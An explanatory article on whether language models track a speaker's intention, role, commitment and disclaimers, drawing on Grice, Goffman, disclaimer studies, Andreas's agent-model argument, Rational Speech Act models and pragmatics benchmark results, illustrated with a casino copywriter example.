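# Whether language models represent intentions, roles and disclaimers in context-dependent statements

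## What does it mean to say or do something without endorsing it?

People often say and do things they do not endorse, as when an actor speaks a murderer's lines or a teacher reads out a slur to discuss it. Listeners usually understand such cases without having to think about them. Researchers now ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can handle them too, and if so, whether a model computes something about what the speaker accepts or only reacts to phrases that often appear in such cases. Both questions first require a clear account of what people are doing when they speak or act without endorsement.

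Suppose a copywriter says, "I wrote the casino's campaign for work. I don't gamble." A listener has to work out her deed, role, intention and stance. Her deed was clearly writing advertisements for a casino, and her role was that of a professional working for a client. She presumably intended to earn her fee by writing copy that would bring people to the tables. Her stance is the attitude she takes to a claim or an act (belief, approval, doubt, rejection). It includes whether she endorses gambling, which means accepting it as good on her own behalf. The natural reading is that she does not.

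She intended the advertisements to persuade people to gamble, but that doesn't mean she approves of gambling. When she says "I don't gamble", she reports a habit, which leaves open whether she disapproves. Plenty of people who never bet have nothing against betting, and a recovering addict may have stopped while still loving it.

Two variants make the example more useful. In the first, the copywriter says, "I wrote the casino's campaign for work, and I'd have done it for free." Her deed and role are the same, but a listener who takes "for work" to mean "does not endorse" would now get the answer backwards. Her reason is a little unclear, since she may love casinos or just love writing advertisements. In the second, she uses the original words, "I wrote the casino's campaign for work. I don't gamble," but she spends her weekends playing roulette and doesn't want her new colleagues to know.

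In a minimal pair, two texts differ in one detail, and that detail changes the correct interpretation. The original remark and the "for free" version are nearly a minimal pair. The original and the insincere version cannot be one because their text is identical. A reader needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a loyalty card in her wallet.

### What a speaker means

The standard starting point is speaker meaning, which is what a speaker intends to convey by an utterance, as distinct from what the words literally mean. The philosopher Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, approached it through two uses of the verb "mean". In the first, spots on the skin mean measles only if the patient has measles. The second, unlike the first, involves a person who means something by the sign. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted.

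Grice argued that the conductor, unlike the spots, meant something because he intended to produce a belief in an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends to make the detective believe something, but he has not told the detective anything. Even an intention that the audience is meant to recognise is not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to see that he intends it, but he has shown her the fact rather than told her of it. Grice illustrated the role of recognition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of a man's wife with another man convinces him whether or not he thinks anyone meant to inform him, whereas a drawing of the same scene convinces him only if he takes it as an attempt to tell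 him something, and not as a doodle.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington, following a later version by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, split the result into three intentions. A speaker S means that *p* by an utterance if S intends

1. to produce in the hearer the belief that *p*;
2. that the hearer recognise intention 1;
3. that the hearer base the belief on that recognition.

The copywriter's statement "I don't gamble" fits this well. Her colleague has only her word, without evidence such as a photograph. If he believes her, it is because he sees that she is trying to tell him.

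Grice also restricted meaning to the speaker's primary intention. If a speaker tells a man something in the hope that he will act on it, the hoped-for action is not part of what the speaker meant. So the casino's profit and the copywriter's fee are not part of what "Your lucky night starts here" means, although they explain why the sentence exists. A listener can understand the advertisement perfectly without knowing who wanted it or why.

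Speakers sometimes suggest things without stating them. The copywriter's "I don't gamble" suggests some distance from the industry, but she can cancel that suggestion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes how a speaker does this by adding "I do not mean to imply" and naming the implication. If she says "I don't gamble, not that I've anything against it," she still reports that she doesn't gamble but no longer suggests that she disapproves.

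Grice thought that hearers identify a speaker's intention in roughly the way they identify the intention behind any action. They presume that the speaker means what people normally mean by the words, unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. They also consider the purpose at hand. If a man shouts for a pump at a fire, for example, they infer that he doesn't want a bicycle pump. An announced intention counts fairly heavily, but Grice did not think it conclusive, since a speaker who has said she will use a familiar expression in an unfamiliar way may slip back into the familiar one.

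The most explicit version of this reasoning comes from sociophonetics, the study of the social side of pronunciation. *Sociophonetics, semantics, and intention* (2020) describes an observer who sees someone act and wonders whether she acted partly to bring about a certain consequence. He grows more confident that she did the more he thinks she would welcome the consequence, and the more likely he thinks she believed it to be. He also considers her alternatives. His confidence falls if she ignored an easy and more effective way to bring about the consequence, and rises if she gave up an attractive option that would have been less likely to produce it.

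Suppose the question is whether a copywriter wanted more people to gamble for its own sake, not as a step towards a fee. Turning down the campaign would have served that end less well, but it would also have cost her the pay, so her accepting the job is little evidence of whether she cared about the end. Now suppose she would have taken the job even without pay, when by turning it down she would have lost nothing and got her evenings back. She must then have wanted something from the work itself, which is why "I'd have done it for free" carries so much weight. This inference depends on the principle's assumption that people weigh what they gain against what they lose, and that everyone involved knows they do.

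### Sincerity and commitment

None of Grice's three intentions requires the speaker to be honest, so a successful lie counts as speaker meaning. The secret roulette player has all three. She wants her colleague to believe that she does not gamble, to recognize that she wants him to believe it, and to believe it because he recognizes this.

According to the philosopher John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969), each kind of speech act expresses a particular state of mind. An assertion expresses a belief, and a promise expresses an intention to do what is promised. The sincerity condition requires the speaker to really have that state, but breaking it does not undo the act. Someone who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still promised. The link between the act and the state shows up when a speaker openly denies having the state, as in "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Both halves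 could be true, yet it is hard to see what anyone could be doing by saying them together.

A listener who asks where a speaker stands may want to know what she privately believes or what she is committed to. Her commitments are what others can fairly hold her to after she has spoken, whatever she believes. The roulette player doesn't believe her own claim that she doesn't gamble, but she is committed to it, so a colleague who runs into her at the casino has reason to complain. He would have less reason if she had only wrinkled her nose whenever the client came up and let him draw his own conclusions.

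Commitment can also outrun belief with no dishonesty anywhere. A union representative who announces the result of a vote that she opposed commits the union, and herself as its officer, to a position she thinks mistaken. Everyone in the room may know this. Many philosophical models of conversation track this public side, treating talk as a way of building up a stock of information that the participants accept for the purposes of the exchange. (Whether a machine can assert anything, and so take on commitments at all, is a separate dispute.)

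### Animator, author and principal

The representative's case shows that "the speaker" may be too coarse a notion. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided it into three roles. The animator produces the sounds, like a "talking machine". The author chose the sentiments and the words. The principal is the one whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary talk, one person fills all three roles. But a person who reads a deposition aloud animates somebody else's words. When an interpreter speaks at a summit, the interpreter animates a translation, a politician is the principal, and an aide may have written the original words. The same person can also switch capacities between sentences, which committee members call changing hats.

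A press secretary can announce a policy without personally endorsing it. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives this example, with the secretary as the animator, a speechwriter as the author and the head of state as the principal. Listeners would be wrong to conclude from her announcement of a new tariff that she favours it. But she is still vouching that it is the government's position, and if she knows it is not, she herself has deceived them.

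The roles are divided differently for a lawyer, who animates her closing argument and probably wrote most of it, while her client is the principal. When she says "My client was at home that night," listeners can't infer that she believes it. She is committed only to not telling the court something she knows to be false, which professional rules forbid. A listener who wants to know whether she believes her client is innocent would have to ask her outside court, and she may not answer.

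An actor animates lines that a playwright wrote. The principal is the character, who means his threats and boasts within the play, but nobody outside the play is the principal. Goffman treated stage acting as a form of embedding, in which a speaker places another speaker inside his own utterance. The actor may still have a stance towards the play as a whole. He may have taken the villain's part because he admires a play that condemns the villain, or he may have taken it for the money.

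In the casino's campaign, the copywriter is the author, whoever reads the radio spot is the animator, and the casino is the principal. When the copywriter later says "I don't gamble", she is all three. Her short remark therefore describes a past act in which the commitment was the casino's, and also makes a present statement that commits only her.

Goffman designed his scheme for talk, but writing a campaign is an action as much as an utterance. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend the three roles to human action in general. The extension seems right, and it applies to everyday cases. A secretary who orders twelve bottles of champagne for a client dinner is buying them for someone else, perhaps from someone else's list. If the shop concludes that she likes champagne, it has mistaken the animator of the purchase for its principal.

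A speaker can be committed to words that don't express her beliefs, but Goffman's definition of the principal includes both commitment and belief, as if they always went together. When the secret roulette player says "I don't gamble," she is the principal in the sense that she must answer for the statement, but not in the sense that it expresses her beliefs.

### Use and mention

A narrower distinction, between using words and mentioning them, covers the teacher and the slur. We use words when we say something with them, and mention them when we quote or discuss the words themselves. "Casinos are loud" uses the word "casinos", while "'Casinos' has seven letters" mentions it and could be true even if no casino had ever existed. The teacher who writes a slur on the board to explain its history mentions it and has not insulted anyone with it, although a pupil may still find it painful to read.

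In print, quotation marks usually signal mention, but speech has no such marks. Goffman observed that when someone asks what a third person said, a speaker can answer "Shut the window" and nobody takes it as a request, because the preceding question makes clear that the words are quoted. He also noted that people mock others by repeating their words in a strident voice, which mentions the words while expressing an attitude toward them.

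That last case is common. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a story in which a woman, Ann, quotes her husband, Don. Ann produces the words but Don is their author, and while reporting them she also takes a stance towards what he did by saying them. Quoting leaves the quoter free to approve, to ridicule or to stay neutral. It can also put a claim in front of an audience without the quoter taking responsibility for it. Open University teaching material describes how the journalist Martin Bashir, interviewing Diana, Princess of Wales, put sensitive points to her as things that newspapers had suggested, which let him make the points while keeping his distance from them.

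Acting differs slightly from mention. An actor who plays Iago uses the words himself, within a pretence he shares with the audience, rather than reporting that Iago said them. In either case, a listener cannot infer from the words what the speaker believes. Cues for quotation include "she said" or a change of voice, while cues for a play include a stage and a ticket. Researchers have tested language models on both kinds of case, and skill at one does not necessarily bring skill at the other.

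### How disclaimers work and fail

"I don't gamble" is a disclaimer, a statement that limits or denies the stance that the speaker's words or acts would otherwise suggest. The sociologists John Hewitt and Randall Stokes introduced the concept in 1975. Weatherall (2023) explains in *Disclaimer* that they wanted to understand how people protect their identities when they foresee an unwelcome inference. Their examples included "I'm not prejudiced but" and "I know this sounds stupid". The speaker foresees what the listener will conclude about her and tries to prevent it. The copywriter foresees that listeners will take someone who "wrote the casino's campaign" to be a gambler.

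Disclaimers can be quite precise. The speaker in Weatherall's own example, "I am a vegetarian but not because of animal cruelty", disowns only one reason for being vegetarian. Disclaimers can also mask the stance they deny. Weatherall reproduces a passage from an interview study of racism by the psychologists Jonathan Potter and Margaret Wetherell (1987), in which a respondent first says that he or she is not against all of "them", and within a few lines asks why immigrants who want welfare don't stay at home. A reader who stopped at the opening words would misreport the respondent's attitude.

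Hamilton, Vohs and McGill (2016) found in *We'll Be Honest, This Won't Be the Best Article You'll Ever Read* that disclaimers often help the people who use them. They studied a slightly wider group of softening phrases, which includes "I'll be honest" as well as proper disclaimers such as "I don't want to be mean, but". In one experiment, 259 adults read about a woman who praises her car and then admits that the radio and the air conditioner won't run at the same time. Readers found her more credible and more likable when she said "God bless it" or "bless its heart" before the complaint than when she used neither phrase. With the phrase, they even liked her better than a woman who had nothing bad to say about the car.

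The second experiment, with 198 Dutch students, compared two Dutch phrases with quite different contents, roughly "I don't want to be difficult, but" and "I still think it's great, but". Both worked about equally well. Readers seem to have responded well to the conventional gesture and paid little attention to what the phrase literally claimed, which suggests that people react to surface cues too.

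Readers who are put on guard can stop liking a speaker more for using a disclaimer. In a fourth experiment, on a review of a television, Hamilton and colleagues asked half of the readers to consider whether the reviewer had an ulterior motive. Without that prompt, the phrase "I've got to be honest, though" raised the reviewer's likability from 4.4 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale. With the prompt, it raised likability only from 4.9 to 5.0. The phrase still raised credibility among the prompted readers, from 4.6 to 5.2, compared with 4.4 to 5.2 among the rest. Only 68 people took part across four conditions, so the exact figures are unreliable. The experiments also measured what readers thought of the speaker, not whether they believed the disclaimer.

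However, the psychologist Amani El-Alayli and colleagues reported in a 2008 article titled after the phrase "I don't mean to sound arrogant, but" that such disclaimers can backfire by drawing attention to the trait the speaker denies and making readers more certain that she has it. *Reconsidering self‐deprecation as a communication practice* describes the best-known disclaimers as so familiar that listeners call them out as strategy. Ann McGill, one of the researchers on the car and television experiments, says in Chicago Booth's *Ann L. McGill Doesn't Want to Be Mean* that some of these phrases have become "a license to kill".

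The way a disclaimer is delivered, apart from what it says, also affects how people respond to it. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012) studied the speed of disclaimers at the end of advertisements. According to PsyPost's *Pulling a fast one* (2011), consumers mostly reacted badly to fast disclaimers, which can suggest that the company has something to hide, but accepted them when they trusted the company. A disclaimer also loses most of its force when the speaker is required to give it. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, one participant dismissed a voice assistant's medical warning as the designers protecting themselves: "You have to say that."

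To see why, suppose the colleague puts the odds that the copywriter does not gamble at three to one, and that a non-gambler in her position would say "I don't gamble" nine times in ten and a secret gambler three times in ten (the numbers are invented). The remark is then three times as likely from a non-gambler, so the colleague's odds should rise to nine to one. If the agency instructs all its staff to say it, gamblers and non-gamblers say it equally often, and the odds should stay at three to one. A disclaimer is evidence of a stance, but how strong it is depends on how often people who don't hold that stance would say the same. Where nearly everybody adds a disclaimer, leaving it out becomes evidence too.

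Listeners also err in the opposite direction and give too little weight to a role they know about. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked people to judge a writer's or speaker's true attitude from a text whose position he had either chosen or been assigned. In the version that Carleton College's *Jones & Harris (1967)* summarises, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro. The researchers predicted that choice would matter most when few people would be expected to hold the position, and all three of their experiments supported this to varying degrees. The work became famous for another finding, which later studies repeatedly confirmed. Readers who know that a writer had no choice still tend to credit him with the views in the essay, which psychologists call correspondence bias. Some of this bias may come from how the researchers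 asked their questions. Park (2018) retested the method in Korea and concluded that the bias was partly an artefact of the method and partly real. Either way, "for work" does not protect the copywriter as fully as it should, and human judgement is an imperfect standard for assessing a machine's.

### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots are language models further trained to answer people. A preference model is a statistical model fitted to choices or ratings to predict which option people will prefer. One kind, the reward model, scores a language model's answers and guides its training. Another, the user model, is a system's stored or inferred description of what one person likes, believes or wants. If an assistant wrongly recorded that the copywriter enjoys casinos,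 the error would be in its user model.

As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. To find out whether these contain information about some property, such as whether a speaker endorses gambling, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand casino advertisements.

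## How could training on text alone teach a model to track a speaker's stance?

In its initial training, a language model only learns to predict the next word, without any information about what the writer believed or wanted. Jacob Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that this task can still teach a model something about writers, because what people write depends on what they believe and want.

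### Why it helps to guess who is writing

Andreas starts from a simple picture of where text comes from. A person has beliefs *B* about how the world is and desires *D* about how it should be. From these she forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention leads her to produce an utterance *U*:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

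The training data contain only utterances, which constantly contradict each other because the people behind them disagree. A single document is usually more consistent, since one person wrote it with one purpose, so its opening gives clues about how it will continue. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", knowing what else a person who believes this would believe helps predict the next word more than knowing about root vegetables does.

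Andreas does not put this into one formula, but it follows from his picture:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{s} P(\text{next word} \mid s, \text{context})\; P(s \mid \text{context})$$

Here *s* is a possible kind of speaker, with certain beliefs, goals and a role. The last term, P(*s* | context), is the probability that this kind of speaker produced the text so far. The term before it is the probability of the next word if that kind of speaker is writing. This probability still depends on the context, because even a speaker whose views we know has to follow the topic and the grammar. The prediction is an average over speakers, weighted by how likely each one is.

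Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same formula with hidden "concepts" in place of speakers. They wanted to explain why a model that reads "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". They proved that the right concept comes to dominate the sum as the number of examples grows. They assumed that each training document has one underlying concept, that the model fits the training data exactly, and that the right concept is among those in the data and differs enough from the rest. Theorists still make the first assumption. For example, *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats a document as words drawn from a hidden context.

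### The copywriter in numbers

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model has read only that a woman wrote a casino's campaign, and from this gives a 0.70 probability that she approves of gambling. That is rather high, but people also infer too much about writers' views from essays when the writers couldn't choose which side to argue. Suppose also that a writer in her position would add "for work" with probability 0.3 if she approves and 0.6 if she doesn't, and would add "I don't gamble" with probability 0.05 if she approves and 0.5 if she doesn't.

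To take account of "for work", multiply each stance's probability by the probability of the phrase under that stance, and then divide by the total:

$$P(\text{approves} \mid \text{"for work"}) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.3}{0.70 \times 0.3 + 0.30 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.21}{0.39} \approx 0.54$$

"I don't gamble" works the same way:

$$P(\text{approves} \mid \text{both phrases}) = \frac{0.21 \times 0.05}{0.21 \times 0.05 + 0.18 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.0105}{0.1005} \approx 0.10$$

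The second phrase changes the probability much more than "for work" does, because approving writers use it a tenth as often as other writers but use "for work" half as often.

Now let the text continue with "Casinos are". If an approving writer would go on with "fun" 40 per cent of the time and any other writer 5 per cent of the time, the sum over speakers gives these predictions:

| What the model has read | P(she approves) | P(next word is "fun") |
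|---|---|---|
| She wrote the campaign | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| She adds "for work" | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| She adds "I don't gamble" | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Suppose she instead follows "for work" with "and I'd have done it for free". If approving writers are ten times as likely as other writers to say that, the probability that she approves rises from 0.54 to 0.92.

The calculation treats the two phrases as independent once we know her stance, but in real speech they probably aren't. Approving writers who say "for work" may be the ones who want some distance from the casino, so they may also be more likely to say "I don't gamble". If their probability of saying it is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the final figure is 0.32. A model that treated the phrases as independent would then overestimate the probability that she disapproves.

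*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model predicts from the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over several. Such a model would treat the copywriter as approving after "for work", since 0.54 is more than half, and would give "fun" a probability of 0.40. After "I don't gamble", that probability would drop to 0.05. Small changes in wording could therefore reverse the model's reading of her stance.

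### The evidence Andreas surveyed

Andreas claims that real language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and of other people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations influence what the models write. He does not claim that models are humanlike, and his claims do not resolve the philosophical objection that text alone can't give a machine meaning.

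Andreas first tested the idea on a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network on them without telling it who wrote each one. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31 per cent fitted an A-author, 33 per cent fitted a B-author, and 36 per cent fitted only an author who believes everything. A probe recovered the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's activations halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in its average state for A-articles, 89 per cent of the statements it produced came from A. Training on prediction alone can therefore lead a model to infer the type of author, at least in an artificial setting with nothing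 else to infer.

For real text, he drew on three earlier studies. Alec Radford and colleagues (2017) had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted good and bad ratings with 92 per cent accuracy, though the network was trained without ratings. When the researchers forced the unit high, the network wrote praise, and when they forced it low, it wrote complaints. This is good evidence that the network tracked the attitude a review expresses, but not that it tracked whether the reviewer meant it, because a seller's glowing review of his own product would presumably set the unit as high as a happy customer's.

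In the second study, Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) used text adventures and descriptions of laboratory work. Their probes recovered facts about objects, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97 per cent accuracy, even when the text only implied them. After the researchers edited the activations to mark a beaker as empty, the model never produced an instruction to pour it out. Andreas interprets these activations as representing belief. But in texts like these the narrator's beliefs rarely differ from the facts, so the result would look much the same if the model represented only the beaker and no person.

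The third study concerned goals. Stephanie Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of a model's answers were truthful. That rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt gave away the answers. The model evidently had some of the right answers available and gave them more often when the text seemed to come from someone who wanted to be right.

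Andreas acknowledged that even with Professor Smith, 42 per cent of the answers were wrong, and that the experiments were all in English and revealed "narrow slices" of beliefs and goals that were useful for particular tasks. He also cited work showing that models had trouble with negation, which they need to handle to interpret "I don't gamble". The models he discussed date from 2022 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so their failures are mostly of historical interest. However, the experiments did not separate expressing an attitude from endorsing it, and better models do not fix that.

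Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, examined what kind of training text this inference requires. They trained small models on equations by made-up agents, each of whom tended to use either the true or the false meaning of an arithmetic operator. In one version, some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. The model then gave truthful answers for a truthful agent even on an operator it had never seen that agent use. In the other version, different agents were truthful about different operators, and the model gave untruthful answers for the most truthful agent.

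If the result carries over to stance, a model can learn to connect different ways of distancing oneself from gambling only if the same sorts of people tend to use them. That seems likely enough for "for work" and "I don't gamble", but it is less obvious for irony or a lawyer's closing argument.

Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Human judges rated 58 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions from the set as truthful, up from 32 per cent before the fine-tuning. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. The researchers noted that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to say no.

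Chatbots add a complication because the next words to predict are the chatbot's, not the user's. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend Andreas's argument to this case in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that initial training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. When the copywriter chats with such a model, her stance matters to the prediction only to the extent that the Assistant's reply depends on it. If she asks it to fix a comma in her advertisement, working out whether she likes casinos would do little to help predict the reply.

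### How a listener reasons about a speaker

The copywriter's example needed a probability for each remark under each stance, and those numbers were invented. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, derives such numbers from the assumption that speakers choose their words sensibly. It has three steps, in which *m* is a meaning and *u* an utterance:

$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [u \text{ is literally true of } m]\; P(m)$$

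$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto L_0(m \mid u)^{\alpha}\; P(u)$$

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m)\; P(m)$$

The bracket equals 1 if the utterance is literally true of the meaning and 0 if not. The literal listener $L_0$ rules out meanings for which the utterance is false and otherwise keeps the prior probabilities. The speaker $S_1$ prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the right meaning. α sets the strength of this preference, and P(*u*) accounts for some utterances being more common or easier to produce than others. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ then infers what the speaker probably meant from what she said.

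Suppose a colleague thinks the copywriter is equally likely to be neutral about casinos or to love them, and that she can say either "I don't mind casinos" or "I love casinos". "I don't mind" is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener still gives each stance a probability of 0.5. A neutral speaker can only say "I don't mind". If α is 1 and both sentences are equally easy to say, a speaker who loves casinos says "I love casinos" two times in three and "I don't mind" one time in three. A pragmatic listener who hears "I don't mind casinos" reasons that she would probably have said "I love casinos" if she loved them, so he gives neutrality a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

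This basic version cannot handle irony because it gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal words exclude, as Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) proved in *(RSA)²*. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the listener has to conclude that the speaker likes blizzards. Their version also sums over rhetorical strategies, such as irony and hyperbole, as the earlier formula sums over speakers. Other versions add the speaker's motive. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, credit such extensions with explaining irony, hyperbole and metaphor.

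Motive also matters for disclaimers. As a Stanford course handout points out, the basic model assumes that speaker and listener both want the listener to get the meaning right. The secret roulette player wants the opposite. To allow for her, the listener can infer the facts *m* and the speaker's goal *g* together:

$$L_1(m, g \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m, g)\; P(m)\; P(g)$$

Suppose her colleague thinks it equally likely that she gambles and that she doesn't. She will say "I don't gamble" only if it is true if she wants to inform him, but either way if she wants to look respectable. If he is 90 per cent sure that she wants to inform him, her remark should raise his estimate of the probability that she doesn't gamble from 0.50 to 0.91. If he is only 50 per cent sure, his estimate should rise to 0.67. People seem to make adjustments like this. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that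 people consider scientific research less credible when they learn that it was privately funded.

Listeners also infer social traits. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) compares GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 371 people who each judged a speaker in one of six everyday dialogues. In one dialogue, the speaker says that a bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500". Across the dialogues, people found precise speakers more competent but also more pedantic. Precision made speakers seem more competent to a greater degree when the setting called for it, as in a report to an insurance agent, than in a casual setting, such as a chat with a friend. All three models reproduced the direction of every effect, but the sizes of the effects differed, and Gemini's effect of setting was often more than twice as large as people's. The models therefore responded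 to the setting as well as the phrase, but this doesn't show that they reasoned about anyone's motives.

### The surface-cue account

This mathematics does not show that language models represent speakers. The sum over speakers follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any perfect predictor of text by people with different stances, however the predictor works inside. A model might have learned only that phrases such as "for work" and "I don't gamble" tend to come before neutral or distant continuations.

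The copywriter's example shows how strong this account is. Each phrase gets a fixed score, equal to the logarithm of how much likelier it is to come from an approving writer than from any other. The total starts at +0.85 for the campaign, then "for work" adds −0.69 and "I don't gamble" adds −2.30. The result is about −2.15, which converts to a probability of 0.10 that she approves, exactly the same answer as the inference about her stance. When cues are independent, the two methods are the same calculation, so a model's success on such cases doesn't show which one it uses.

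Training doesn't obviously favour the richer method either. If "for work" almost always precedes neutral text, a model that relies on the phrase makes few errors, so training puts little pressure on it to learn more. Andreas acknowledged that a purely "syntactic" model might explain the results on beakers and other objects. Joshi and colleagues conceded that the features their models used to group truthful writers might be spurious.

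Some failures look like what the sceptic would expect. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues gave a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a story in which a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an exam, "This one is really sharp." The model gave a probability of 0.99 to the reading that the pupil is smart. Marks and colleagues mention bizarre answers to famous riddles that had been altered so that the answer should change. They suggest that the model is simulating a sensible character but lacks the ability to do it well. That may be right, but if the theory can explain every odd answer this way, odd answers can't be evidence against it.

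The strongest argument that text alone could teach a model to track stance is that representing stance requires fewer links. Suppose there are 50 ways for speakers to distance themselves from gambling and 50 things that follow from doing so, such as declining a trip to Las Vegas or skipping the office poker night. Linking every signal directly to every consequence takes 2,500 links, while routing them through a single internal variable for stance takes 100. Linking a new signal to that variable also connects it to all 50 consequences. Training should therefore favour something like a representation of stance, but only if the signals and consequences are varied enough for the reduction in links to matter.

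### Minimal pairs that separate the accounts

A useful test keeps the familiar phrases in place and changes what they imply. Andreas's best-known example doesn't quite do this. GPT-3 continued a story in which Pat was about to watch a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. When the story called Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall together. When it described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first. But "physicist" goes with correct physics in ordinary text, so that association alone could explain the result. A better test would put a physicist, Pat, and a newcomer, Lee, in the same story and change only the last name, from "Pat predicts" to "Lee predicts". Both versions would then contain the same cues, and the model would have to connect each one with the right person.

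The same method works for the copywriter, using the pair "I wrote the casino's campaign for work. I don't gamble" and "I wrote the casino's campaign for work. My boss doesn't gamble." A model that reacts to any mention of not gambling will treat her as distant from casinos in both, while one that tracks her stance should stay near 0.54 in the second, since her boss's habits are little evidence of her views. Another pair uses the same words in a different order: "I write casino adverts for work and play roulette for fun" and "I write casino adverts for fun and play roulette for work." A model that only matches phrases, without tracking what each one attaches to, cannot tell these apart.

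In the most informative pair, the two accounts predict changes in opposite directions. Her original remark, "I don't gamble," follows either "The agency makes all its staff say they don't smoke" or "The agency makes all its staff say they don't gamble." After the first sentence, her remark counts fully as evidence of her views, and the probability that she approves falls to 0.10. After the second, her remark is compulsory and so no evidence of her views, and the probability should stay at 0.54. But a model that adds up phrases should give a lower probability after the second sentence than after the first, because the second contains more talk of not gambling.

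A sceptic can answer that the model has also learned a pattern for compulsory statements, which is hard to rule out for any one pair. Testers can make this explanation less plausible by inventing the cue. Suppose a story explains that people in a certain office wear a green badge when they speak for a client and a red one when they speak for themselves. The copywriter then says "Casinos are wonderful" while wearing one badge or the other. No training text links green badges to indifference about gambling, so a model that gets both versions right, and uses the difference when judging whether she would enjoy a weekend in Las Vegas, must have worked out the link from the story. Researchers would have to look at the model's activations to find out whether it did so through an internal variable for her stance.

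## How well do models judge a speaker's intention, role and commitment?

A model is unlikely to pass a test with invented cues, such as the coloured badges, by matching familiar phrases. Most published tests are easier to pass. Researchers give a model a short story and a remark, offer it a few answers, and count how often it picks the one they consider correct. The score is more informative when compared with that of a very simple rule, such as always choosing the answer that contradicts the speaker's words. If the rule does about as well as the model, the model's score is little evidence that it worked out what the speaker meant.

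### Irony and deceit

PragMega is a collection of English multiple-choice questions, mostly about remarks not meant literally. Jennifer Hu and colleagues used it in 2023 to compare language models with people. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 520 of its questions.

In one question on irony, two children are fighting in the back of a car on holiday, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The correct answer is that he doesn't want to listen to them argue. The wrong answers are that he enjoys the fighting, that the air conditioning is cooling them down, and that he has remembered his wife's birthday.

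In one question on deceit, Henry switches off the television and picks up a textbook shortly before his mother comes in and asks what he has been doing. He replies, "Reading." The model has to identify why he says this, and the correct answer is that he doesn't want to get into trouble for not studying.

Both speakers say something they don't believe. The father wants the children to notice this, but Henry's plan fails if his mother notices. In Grice's terms, the father means that the noise is getting on his nerves, and Henry means that he has been reading.

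The table gives the percentage of correct answers with three prompts. One asked for only an answer, one told the model to think step by step, and one added a summary of Grice's theory of conversation. Guessing at random among four answers would give 25 per cent.

| Model | Irony: answer only | Irony: step by step | Irony: with Grice | Deceit: answer only | Deceit: step by step | Deceit: with Grice |
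|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 86 | 92 | 97 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 66 | 73 | 78 | 74 | 76 |
| phi-4 | 74 | 67 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64 | 56 | 72 | 90 | 85 | 94 |
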